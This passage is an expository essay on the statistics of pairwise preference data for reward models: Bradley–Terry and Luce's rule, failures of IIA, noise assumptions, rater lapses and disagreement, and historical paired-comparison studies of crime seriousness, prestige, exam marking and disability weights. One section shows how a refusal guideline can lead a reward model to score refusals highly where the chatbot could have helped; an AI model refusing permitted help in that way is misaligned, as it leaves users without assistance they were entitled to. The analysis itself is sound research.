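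The fitted ranking of A and B therefore depends on where raters place C, which violates Arrow's condition, although the fitted probabilities satisfy Luce's. The same reversal would happen if the developer collected all three pairs separately instead of asking for rankings. It can happen only because these choices don't follow Bradley–Terry.

### Testing the assumption

Failing the product test would rule out Luce's rule, but passing it can't establish that IIA holds for larger menus, because the test uses only pairwise choices. The car and the two buses each win half of their pairwise comparisons. These results pass the test perfectly, and Bradley–Terry fits them with three equal scores, but its predictions are wrong when commuters can choose among all three.

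The direct test is to measure the odds of A over B with and without a third option. The general product rule that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm proved also allows indirect tests, which work even if nobody chooses between A and B alone. Suppose people choose from a menu of A, B and C, from the pair B and D, and from the pair A and D. The odds of A over B from the first menu, multiplied by the odds of B over D and of D over A from the pairs, should equal 1.

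A thorough test is far more difficult because choices can follow Luce's rule in almost every menu and break it in a few, so a general test has to cover all of them. Ten responses can form 1,013 different menus of two or more, and 20 can form more than a million. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) proved that the number of choices even the best possible test needs in the worst case grows at least exponentially with the number of options.

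The minimum amount of data needed to test this assumption is much lower for a developer who cares only about pairs of responses. It then grows in proportion to the number of responses, although a practical test may need more. Even that test is impossible with the usual reward-model dataset, because it contains no cycles of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A.

Luce estimated that it would take thousands of choices to compare precisely the odds of choosing one option over another when only those two are offered and when a third is added. Seshadri and Ugander report that the standard tests economists later developed for this assumption, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), are often wrong, rejecting IIA in data simulated to satisfy it and accepting it in data that violate it.

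A developer who suspects a particular violation needs far less data. In the bus example, the odds of choosing the car over the blue bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1 when the red bus is added. Asking 200 people to choose from each menu would usually be enough to detect that change. A developer could run the same test with a few sets of near-duplicate responses, though finding no violation there would be little evidence that decoys cause none.

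### Norms that depend on the menu

Each example so far involves a mixture of people or a psychological bias, but someone can also break contraction consistency on principle. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake chooses a small slice over a medium one. If the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The guest's choices look erratic until we know the rule against taking the largest slice. On this view, a violation of IIA isn't evidence of an error until we know what the chooser was trying to do.

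Moral philosophers have found similar patterns in what people are morally permitted to do. Frances Kamm's principle of secondary permissibility says that an act can become permissible as a substitute for something worse. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a bystander into its path, which will crush the bystander's legs. Many people think pushing the bystander would be wrong. Now suppose you could also permissibly turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill the same bystander, and you would do so if you didn't push. According to Kamm, this added option makes it permissible to push the bystander, since losing both legs is better for that person than dying.

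In Joe Horton's all-or-nothing problem, adding an option makes a permissible choice seem wrong. Suppose you can save a child's life by sacrificing your arms. Most people think you may do this but don't have to. Now suppose the same sacrifice could save either one child or two. Doing nothing still seems permissible, but saving only one seems wrong, because you could save the other without sacrificing anything more. Horton points out the awkward implication that if you aren't going to save both, it seems you ought to save neither.

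*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* tries to avoid this conclusion with conditional permissions. Saving only one child is wrong when you could save both, but it is permissible *given that* you aren't going to save both. Adding the option to save both changes which acts are permissible, but it doesn't make saving one child a worse outcome than saving none. Someone who judges outcomes rather than acts could therefore rank those two options the same way whether or not saving both is possible.

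Guidelines often ask raters to judge what the chatbot did. Imagine one with these rules:

1. A refusal is acceptable only when no safe partial answer is on offer.
2. Any acceptable response beats any unacceptable one.
3. Among acceptable responses, a safe partial answer beats a refusal, and a refusal beats a response that changes the subject.

A user asks which cleaning products to mix for a stronger descaler. One response refuses to help, and another changes the subject and recommends a new kettle. A rater who sees only these two picks the refusal, because it is acceptable and ranks higher under rule 3. A third response gives a safe partial answer, explaining that citric acid works by itself and should not be mixed with bleach. A rater who sees all three must put the partial answer first. The refusal is now unacceptable, so it ranks last, below the response that changes the subject.

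Both verdicts follow the guideline. If a dataset contains equal numbers of these pairs and of rankings split into pairs, the refusal and the change of subject get the same score, as if raters couldn't decide between them.

Showing only pairs would hide the conflict, but it would leave unclear which responses count as "on offer". The rater may see two responses, but the chatbot could have written any response, including the safe partial answer. If raters consider only the pair they see, they will prefer a refusal whenever the other response is worse, and the reward model may learn to score refusals highly on prompts where the chatbot could have helped.

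One possible solution, suggested by conditional permissions, is for the developer to tell raters to assume that the chatbot will give one of the responses shown, and to say which would be better. The refusal then ranks above the change of subject whether or not a partial answer was possible. But this drops part of the original rule, because raters can now penalise a refusal for being unnecessary only if they see the better answer next to it.

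### Redescribing the options

A common reply is that these cases describe the options in too little detail. On this view, the polite guest chooses between taking the largest slice available and leaving it for someone else, rather than between a medium slice and a small one. Likewise, "refusing when a safe partial answer was available" and "refusing when none was" are different options. Each can have its own score, so IIA still holds.

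If every change to the menu creates new options, no option ever appears on two menus, so the odds between two options can never be compared across menus. IIA then can't fail, but it also can't be used to predict what people will choose from a new menu. To make it informative, someone must decide which changes to the menu create a new option. Sen's point applies here, because that decision depends on the norm the person is following and can't be inferred from the choices.

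Dropping the assumption would also make reward models less practical, because a response would no longer have a single score. A reward model normally scores a response using only the prompt and that response, not the alternatives that the rater saw. If the score also depended on the alternatives, each response in a set of ten could need 511 scores, one for every menu that contains it and at least one other response.

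The refusal guideline depends much less on the menu, since all that matters is whether a safe partial answer is available. If the writer changes "on offer" to "possible", the prompt usually determines whether one is, whichever responses the rater sees. The score can then depend only on the prompt and the response, as the model requires. However, the rater must work out whether a safe partial answer is possible even when neither response gives one.

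### Models that allow for similarity

For duplicates, economists have long had models that drop constant odds. In nested logit, the modeller sorts the options into groups of similar ones, such as a group for the buses. A number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the members of a group count as separate options. Each group has the weight

(sum of e^(r/λ) over its members)^λ,

and people choose a group in proportion to its weight. Within the group, they choose each member in proportion to e^(r/λ).

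If the car and both buses score 0, the car has weight 1 and the bus group has weight 2^λ. When λ is 1, the car's share is a third, as in Luce's model. It is 41% when λ is 0.5, and approaches a half as λ approaches 0.

Nested logit also changes the predictions for pairs. Between groups, the log-odds equal the score gap, as in Bradley–Terry, but within a group they equal the gap divided by λ, so small differences between similar responses count for more. The model can therefore fit the rejected novelist's problem, in which raters clearly prefer a slightly improved frank reply to the original but are divided when comparing either version with the warm reply. Suppose λ is 0.05, the two frank replies are in one group, and the improved version scores 0.15 higher than each of the other two replies. It then beats the original 95% of the time, but the warm reply only 54% of the time.

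Correlated probit uses Thurstone's normal disturbances but allows those of similar options to be correlated. Huber and colleagues cite a version that Hausman and Wise published in 1978. If the three transport options have equal scores and equal spreads, and the buses' disturbances have a correlation of 0.9, the car's share is 45%. The model doesn't require sorting options into groups, but 1,000 responses have 499,500 pairwise correlations. A developer would have to estimate these from how similar the texts are, since most pairs of responses are never compared in the data.

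Neither model can explain the attraction effect or the refusal guideline. Both are random utility models, so adding an option can never make people more likely to choose an existing one, and adding a safe partial answer can't move a refusal below a change of subject in the ranking.

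## The assumption of logistic noise, and what the noise stands for

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors follow a logistic distribution, are independent and symmetric, and are equally noisy in every comparison. The logistic shape is the least important of these assumptions. The model doesn't specify the source of the noise, which could be one rater's inconsistency, disagreement between raters, or something else that wasn't recorded.

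### The shape of the curve

If you stretch Thurstone's normal curve sideways by a factor of about 1.7, it stays within one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere. Luce's 1959 book included a table of both models' predictions for pairs, and Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, calls them "virtually identical".

The logistic and normal curves give noticeably different predictions when choices are nearly certain. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. With logistic noise, C should beat A about once in 362 comparisons, and with normal noise about once in 2,000. Telling these apart would take thousands of comparisons of A and C, and a few careless clicks would spoil the result.

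Gumbel disturbances to the individual responses produce the logistic curve, but Yellott showed that some other, more contrived distributions do too. Paired comparisons alone therefore cannot show that the disturbances are Gumbel, however many are collected. When people also choose from sets of three, the Gumbel distribution is the only one consistent with Luce's rule.

Yellott also found a simple property that singles out Gumbel noise. Someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should presumably be just as likely to pick coffee when offered ten identical servings of each. If each serving gets its own independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. With normal noise, the favourite drink's share would approach 100% as the number of servings grew.

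The noise is roughly normal if a rater's impression of a response is the sum of many small signals, and roughly Gumbel if the impression depends only on the strongest of many signals. Neither account describes the kettle rater very well. That rater's mistakes come from overlooking an error or miscounting, and there is no particular reason for such slips to follow either distribution.

### Equal noise

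Some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose two short answers about limescale differ in quality by 1 point, and so do two long answers about drug interactions. Raters pick the better limescale answer 88% of the time but the better medical answer only 62% of the time, because they struggle to check the medical answers. The fitted Bradley–Terry gaps are 2.0 and 0.5. They differ despite the equal quality differences because each gap is the quality difference relative to the noise in raters' judgments.

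If the noise varies between responses to the same prompt, the ranking itself can come out wrong. Suppose A is worth 2 points, B 1.5 and C nothing. A is long and technical, so raters' impressions of it vary widely, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Their impressions of B and C have a standard deviation of only 0.5. With independent normal noise, the results are as follows:

| Comparison | Share won by the first response |
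|---|---|
| A against B | 55% |
| A against C | 69% |
| B against C | 98% |

A is the best response and wins most of its comparisons with both B and C. But if raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted ranking follows total wins, and with a hundred comparisons of each pair, B wins 143 times and A wins 124. B ranks first because raters can easily see that it is better than C. A reward model trained on such data would favour answers whose quality is easy to see.

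Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fit ranks responses by their average value when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. This holds whether the noise is logistic, normal or uniform, so a developer who needs only a ranking has good reason not to worry about the shape of the noise distribution.

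### Independent errors

A rater's errors in judging two responses are unlikely to be independent when the responses share most of their text. A rater who overrates a frank reply to a rejected novelist will also overrate the same reply with one clumsy sentence removed. The shared error cancels out when the rater compares the two, so the small improvement decides the comparison.

Suppose the improvement is worth half a point and each impression has a standard deviation of 1. With independent normal errors, the improved reply wins 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, it wins 87% of the time. The fitted gap more than triples, from about 0.6 to 1.9, although the improvement is the same. A dataset with many lightly edited pairs could therefore cause a reward model to overestimate how much small edits matter.

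### Symmetric errors

A click records which response seemed better, but not by how much. This causes trouble when errors in one direction are larger than errors in the other. In the kettle example, suppose 60% of raters don't know that mixing bleach and vinegar gives off chlorine, so they choose D over A because it is shorter. The other 40% spot the danger and choose A. D wins 60% of the comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives it a lead of about 0.4, even though most raters saw only a small difference in its favour and the rest saw a very large one against it.

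Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer state the general problem in *Time Will Tell* (2018; journal version 2021). If the noise averages zero but can otherwise have any distribution, choice frequencies never reveal which option has the higher average value. An option chosen 99% of the time could still have the lower average value if the other 1% of judgments go against it strongly enough. They add that specialists already knew this but rarely said so.

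In their example, a person whose attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with a probability of 1/20. The person takes the safe payment 60% of the time, even though the lottery is worth about 0.05 more to them on average. This happens because the lottery seems better by up to 2.31 units of value when they like risk, but worse by at most 0.83 when they dislike it. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude from the choices that the safe payment is worth more.

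But that average depends on the unit. The calculation gives a guaranteed payment of 1 the same value whatever the chooser's attitude to risk. If we instead fix the value of a guaranteed payment of 20, the safe option is worth more on average. The example still shows that symmetry is a substantial assumption, but we can't determine which option is worth more on average until we choose a common unit. The kettle case is clearer because, under the guideline, A should win.

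### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes. People usually choose faster when the options differ more, so a quick choice suggests a large difference. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks as simple as saying which of two numbers is larger.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and the clicks are ranked from fastest to slowest. If A always has at least as many clicks as B, counting from the fastest, then A's average value is at least as high as B's. This holds for noise of any shape, as long as larger momentary differences lead to faster choices. If B leads 20 to 10 among the fastest 30 clicks, the test is inconclusive, because B's supporters may be fewer but feel more strongly, as the raters who spotted the bleach do.

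With symmetric noise, response times can also rank two responses, X and Y, that nobody has compared directly. Suppose a third response, Z, beats X with probability p. The method uses the fastest (1 − p)/p of the clicks for Z, which is the fastest quarter if p is 80%. Because the noise is symmetric, the slowest click in that group came from a momentary difference between Z and X exactly twice the average. The longer that click took, the smaller the average difference. Repeating this for Z and Y shows which of X and Y is closer to Z, and therefore better.

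Machine learning researchers have started to use this idea through the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence builds up unevenly while a person decides. It drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the difference in value, and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that if you ignore response times, a simple version of the model reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry. On this account, the noise is in the evidence the rater gathers. A hurried rater who settles for half as much evidence produces half the log-odds from the same difference in value.

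*ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) lets values differ between raters and uses response times to estimate their average, which choices alone may not reveal.

Response times will probably be less informative about the strength of a judgment when raters apply a guideline. Long responses take longer to read, whatever their quality. The kettle rater may spot a dangerous step in ten seconds but need two minutes to count factual errors, so the time also depends partly on which rule decided the comparison. A developer would have to account for response length and the deciding rule before treating a fast click as a strong judgment.

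### Choices that are nearly certain

A strict veto creates a different problem, because no finite gap between two scores gives a probability of 100%. If raters follow the kettle guideline perfectly, A beats D every time. A gap of 5 gives A a 99.3% probability of winning and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, so fitting the model keeps pushing the scores apart, as it would with a single click.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if the reward gap between two responses is infinite, the ideal trained chatbot never writes the losing one. This is true however high the developer sets β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the penalty fails to keep the chatbot close to that model.

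This can happen without a real veto, because a response that would win 80% of the time in the long run can easily win all of the few comparisons recorded, and datasets usually have only one per pair. A separate reward model gives some protection, because its limited training keeps the reward gaps moderate. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model and loses that protection, though developers can still stop training early.

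Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the plain win rate. A response's value is then its average chance of beating a response drawn from those used to collect the data. Win rates can't exceed 100%, so the differences between them are bounded. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often, the comparisons come from the same model, and β is 0.1. The table shows how many times as often the ideal trained chatbot writes the better one:

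| Win rate of the better response | With Bradley–Terry | With IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 90% | about 3,500,000,000 | 55 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 |

IPO treats a rise from 90% to 100% like a rise from 50% to 60%. This is sensible if a perfect record is mostly luck, but less so if the guideline's writer intended a veto, because the chatbot will still occasionally write the response with the poisonous step. Someone has to decide whether a 100% record reflects a veto or only a single comparison, because this can't be determined from the clicks.

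Near-certain choices also make predictions about other pairs unstable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives an example that fits the kettle responses. Suppose A and B have each been compared only with D, and B beats D 98% of the time. If A beats D 98.01% of the time, the model predicts that A and B are about equally likely to win against each other. If A beats D 99.99% of the time, it predicts that A will beat B 99.5% of the time. (The paper prints 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) A change of two percentage points in how often raters overlook the bleach thus moves the prediction from a tie to near-certainty, though it has no bearing on whether A is better than B.

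### Lapses

A lapse is a choice made at random because the rater wasn't paying attention or couldn't decide. If 20% of choices are lapses, half of those go to the worse response. Even a response that every attentive rater prefers then wins at most 90% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry score gap that matches its win rate is at most ln 9, or about 2.2.

If the latent gap would produce a win rate of σ(gap) without lapses, and λ is the share of coin flips, then

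P(A beats B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × σ(gap).

Lapses shrink large gaps more than small ones. The table shows the effect when λ is 20%:

| Latent gap | Win rate with lapses | Gap that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 86% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 90% | 2.2 |
| No limit (a veto) | 90% | 2.2 |

A gap of 6 becomes almost impossible to distinguish from a strict veto. Lapses prevent infinite gaps, but the limit they set reflects how attentive the raters are, not how serious the flaw is.

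The limit applies only to direct comparisons, because the model still adds the gaps and overestimates the total, as it did for the kettle rater who made mistakes in 5% of comparisons. Comparing every pair directly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose attentive raters always choose A over B, B over C and A over C, but lapses reduce each of these win rates to 90%. If the data include all three pairs equally often, the fitted gaps between neighbours are about 1.6, and the predicted win rate for every pair is wrong by about six percentage points.

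A statistician can put λ into the model, as Chawla and colleagues did when they added coin tosses to their mixtures for language models. A developer can estimate λ by including pairs with an obvious answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this in a study where people rated how similar two responses were. In some pairs the responses were identical, and 46 of 48 judgments of these pairs gave the highest possible rating. The other two were not far below it. The raters were evidently paying attention, but identical texts are easy to recognise, and the same raters might still have guessed on hard pairs.

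### Three sources of variation

Suppose A beats B in 80% of comparisons. The fitted gap between their scores is ln 4, or about 1.4, whether each rater wavers or the raters firmly disagree with one another. A developer can distinguish these cases by asking the same rater again and comparing the answers with those of other raters. But if an unclear rule misleads every rater in the same way, the answers may show no variation.

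| What happens | Same rater agrees on a repeat | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater chooses A 80% of the time | 68% | 68% |
| 80% of raters always choose A and 20% always choose B | 100% | 68% |
| All raters misread a rule and choose B | 100% | 100% |

In the second case, which Sun and colleagues describe, every response has a fixed true value r and each rater adds a personal bias b. The rater picks A if r(A) + b(A) is greater than r(B) + b(B). For every prompt and every pair of responses, the difference between the two biases must follow the standard logistic distribution across raters.

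That last assumption is consistent, because if every bias is an independent Gumbel variable with the same spread, all the bias differences are logistic. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. The sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences aren't independent, since both involve B.

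Raters do change their minds, at least when reporting their own preferences, although this account, taken literally, implies that they never do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged the same pairs again three days later favoured the same response in 68% of the comparisons, which would fit the first row of the table. Participants who had called a response "much better" favoured it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". A model with a score gap and wavering raters would predict this difference. The study had only 75 repeats, though, and counted a switch to "about the same" as a change.

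Sun and colleagues' alternative, which puts the randomness in the act of comparing, fits those results better. But it can't account for lasting differences between people, for which there is also evidence. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters gave stable answers when they saw a pair again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order, but different raters agreed much less. The rank correlation between raters was 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. The raters judged similarity rather than quality, but the results suggest that people can be consistent and still disagree about a criterion that is open to interpretation.

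### How often raters agree

OpenAI reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If all the disagreement came from raters being inconsistent in their own choices, each rater would choose the favoured response about 84% of the time in a typical pair. The agreement rate alone can't show whether raters were inconsistent or had different preferences from one another.

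Agreement looks lower when raters can declare a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time, plus or minus 14 points. Two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed 82% of the time. Less noise could explain the AI judges' higher agreement, but so could shared biases. Their answers sometimes depended on which idea came first. On significance and clarity, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders only 72% to 76% of the time. If a developer shuffles the order, an effect like this looks like random noise in the data, though it has a definite cause.

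A detailed guideline can remove much of the disagreement, as it did when Röttger and colleagues' participants labelled hateful posts, but the remaining errors can still do harm. Suppose the kettle guideline doesn't specify whether to count a false claim once or every time it appears. If every rater counts repetitions and the guideline's writer didn't intend that, the raters will agree on the wrong answers. Hiring more raters would make the developer more confident in those answers without correcting them.

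In Sun and colleagues' formula, if every rater has the same bias about response A, that bias is added to r(A), and no comparison can separate the two. They rule out shared biases by assuming that the bias differences follow a logistic distribution with an average of zero.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a related problem with the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can pass every repeat test for consistency while judging something the developer didn't ask about. They recommend asking raters how they interpret the criteria and checking whether different groups use them differently. The developer might build a model for each group if raters disagree because they value different things, but should rewrite the question if they disagree about what it means.

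Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, objects that random utility models treat people's choices as noisy readings of one shared truth, when people can legitimately differ in their values. The objection applies to Bradley–Terry with one score per response, but not to every random utility model, since a distribution over rankings can describe a divided population. It has less force when raters apply a detailed guideline, because their judgments can be checked against it. For example, if two kettle raters count different numbers of errors, at least one has miscounted. But treating a disagreement about whether the novelist needs frankness or warmth as noise assumes that the question has one correct answer.

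### When two groups share one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following. Anthropic's early dataset combined comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one, and the input to a reward model trained on all of them doesn't include which criterion the rater was using.

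To measure the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that gave each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. Much of what looked like noise in the combined data came from the different instructions used for the two datasets.

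They then tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52% of cases, and the model trained on harmlessness alone did so in 4%. The model trained on both did so in 25%, because its single score averaged the helpfulness and harmlessness instructions when each should sometimes have overruled the other. When they instead judged each response by the low end of its range of scores, the rate on the combined data fell as low as 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

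Even if each group follows Bradley–Terry exactly, the pooled data generally don't. Suppose the rejected novelist can receive a blunt reply (A), a balanced one (B) or a purely warm one (C). Half of raters value frankness and favour A over B, and B over C, by odds of 9 to 1 each. The other half dislike bluntness and favour B over C, and C over A, by the same odds. Multiplying the odds gives each group's third percentage:

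| Raters | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who value frankness | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Those who dislike bluntness | 1.2% | 90% | 10% |
| Everyone | 45.6% | 90% | 54.4% |

The first two rows pass the product test, but the third fails it badly. From the pooled results for A against B and B against C, Bradley–Terry predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 54%. Averaging probabilities isn't the same as averaging scores, because the logistic curve isn't straight.

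Some mixtures do fit. If the second group exactly reversed the first group's preferences, every pair would split evenly and three equal scores would fit perfectly, even though they wouldn't describe anyone's preferences.

One remedy is to give each group its own scores. *MiCRo* (2025) does this for reward models, with weights on the groups that vary by prompt. But *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that paired comparisons alone can't identify the hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A developer who records which rater made each comparison, and asks each rater about many pairs, has more information about these types than one who pools anonymous comparisons.

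Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the developer does fit a single score to everyone, and raters compare every pair equally often, the score ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they outrank. Like the clicks, the Borda count doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a small inconvenience but deprives a few of information they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons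 alone, even with unlimited data. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that when each pair has exactly one click, the fit does put first any response that beats all the others in the data. However, those data depend on which rater happened to see each pair, and may not match what most raters would choose.

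## What happened when norm-guided judgments were put on a scale

Since the 1920s, researchers have asked people which of two crimes is more serious, which of two jobs carries more prestige, which of two essays is better and which of two patients should get a kidney. They then fitted Thurstone's model, or a relative such as Bradley–Terry, to the answers. Most of these questions call for something close to the goodness-of-a-kind judgments that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, and none is about what people would like for themselves.

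### The seriousness of crimes

Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and guessed when the two seemed equal. Thurstone gave them definitions of the offences, because some students in a trial run hadn't known all the terms, but no rule for judging seriousness.

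Thurstone gave each offence a scale value and then estimated how widely judgments of it varied. Seduction, for example, had a value of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, and forgery had a value of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613. The gap between their values is 0.71, and the spread of the difference is √(0.438² + 0.613²), or 0.75, so the gap is 0.94 times the spread. On a normal curve, that predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. Some other predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. With 266 students, chance alone produces errors of about 3 points.

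The model did well on a real test, closely fitting 171 percentages with 36 adjustable numbers (19 values and 19 spreads, less an arbitrary zero and unit). Bradley–Terry would have had only 18 adjustable numbers, because it assumes the same spread for every offence, so the result doesn't show that it would have fitted as well.

Thurstone's theory describes one person who judges the same pair many times. His data came from 266 people who judged each pair once, which he called "a weak point in the argument". He argued that the good fit made it reasonable to pool their judgments.

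That reply is not enough, because a good fit to pooled answers doesn't show that each person has a scale of seriousness. In a later repetition, *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988), 80 students compared all pairs of 10 crimes, and Thurstone's model fitted their pooled answers excellently. But 69% of the averaged data combined answers from distinct subgroups, who divided the crimes into sets that they treated as incomparable in seriousness. Borg concluded that the scale describes a regularity of the population.

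When Thurstone's students compared homicide with rape directly, 56% called homicide more serious, but his scale ranked rape higher because of how the two fared against the other 17 offences. Thurstone thought unreliable data might explain the reversal. If students were really split evenly, a majority this large would appear about one time in 20. A fit that uses every comparison can also reverse a real majority, as in the earlier example where a decoy lifted B above A.

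Coombs (1967) repeated Thurstone's 1927 study with a comparable group of American students in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*. Trynes (1993) reports in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* that the two rankings agreed closely overall, but rape fell to second place and the other sex offences fell relative to crimes against people and property. About seventy years after Thurstone, Stone (2000) gave the original pairs and definitions to 260 college students in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*. Stone calls the similarity remarkable, but the correlation between the old and new scale values was only 0.51. The 1927 values therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the later ones. Bootlegging, a crime of the Prohibition era, moved the most.

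The model can fit each generation separately, so these changes don't count against it, but they limit what the scale values mean. Thurstone said at the outset that he was measuring seriousness "as judged" and that the judgments might be quite wrong by an objective standard.

The method also handles near-unanimous judgments badly. On Thurstone's normal curve, a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of judges choosing one crime over another adds 0.025 units to the gap between the two, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.272. Trynes reports that researchers therefore treat 0% and 100% as missing data, and that some also leave out anything at or above 98% or at or below 2%. When 78 New Zealand students and soldiers compared 10 crimes, so many pairs were close to unanimous that Trynes had to use a method for incomplete data. If a guideline included a veto, the veto would decide these near-unanimous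 pairs, so a good fit to the remaining pairs would provide little evidence about the veto.

### Prestige and Luce's axiom

Most of this research fitted a model and checked the result, but *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige* (Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo, 1974) tested the assumption behind the Bradley–Terry formula more directly. People judged the prestige of occupations by comparing them in pairs or ranking them. Such judgments, like guideline-based ones, leave the rater's own taste aside, since someone can rank judges above gardeners and still prefer gardening.

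Luce's choice axiom received "qualified support", but his ranking postulate did not hold up. The postulate extends the axiom to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. If three occupations have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, the first comes top with probability 5/10 and the second then beats the third with probability 3/5, so the probability of that order is 30%.

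This failure matters to developers who split rankings into pairs for training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Pairs taken from a ranking are guaranteed to have the same odds as pairs people judge directly only if the postulate holds. Skvoretz and colleagues still thought Luce's theory could put prestige on a scale if researchers structured any ranking task appropriately.

### Marking exams

Some examiners now mark essays by reading two pieces of student work at a time and deciding which is better. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many such decisions gives each piece a score. In 2012 Alastair Pollitt described an adaptive version, in which software pairs pieces whose current scores are close, because the result of a lopsided comparison is nearly certain and adds little information. Pollitt reported reliabilities above 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

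The usual measure in this field is scale separation reliability, which is

(variance of the fitted scores − average squared error of those scores) / variance of the fitted scores.

If the fitted scores have a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.4, the reliability is 0.9. Both inputs come from the fitted model, so the measure depends on the model being correct.

Tom Bramley's 2015 simulations showed that adaptive pairing inflates this figure, which can be well above zero even when the simulated judges choose at random. If every judge tosses a coin, half of the essays win their first comparison by luck, and the software then pairs these winners with one another. An essay that wins again gets extra credit for beating a "strong" opponent, while one that loses twice sinks to the bottom. The software rarely pairs essays at the top with essays at the bottom, so later comparisons do little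 to correct the early luck. The scores spread out, and the formula treats the spread as real differences in quality.

High reliability is possible without adaptive pairing, but it takes many comparisons. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 of these assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons for each piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. A response in a typical reward-model dataset is compared only once.

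### Comparing states of health

The largest of these projects put illnesses on a scale. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each disease, which requires a "disability weight" for every condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death. In 2012 Joshua Salomon and colleagues published weights for 220 health states. About 14,000 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and about 16,000 more on the internet, read short descriptions of two people and said which was healthier. The researchers fitted a probit model, which is Thurstone's model with equal spreads.

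The results from each survey correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. This surprised researchers who expected ideas of health to depend heavily on culture.

But the comparisons alone could not supply the weights. The study multiplies each weight by the number of people affected and the time they spend ill, so five people who live for a year with a condition weighted 0.2 count the same as one lost year of life. Judging which of two people is healthier doesn't involve that kind of trade-off. Salomon and colleagues also asked some of the internet respondents which of two health programmes did more good overall, one that prevented deaths or one that prevented an illness in a larger number of people. They used these answers to convert the fitted scores into weights between 0 and 1.

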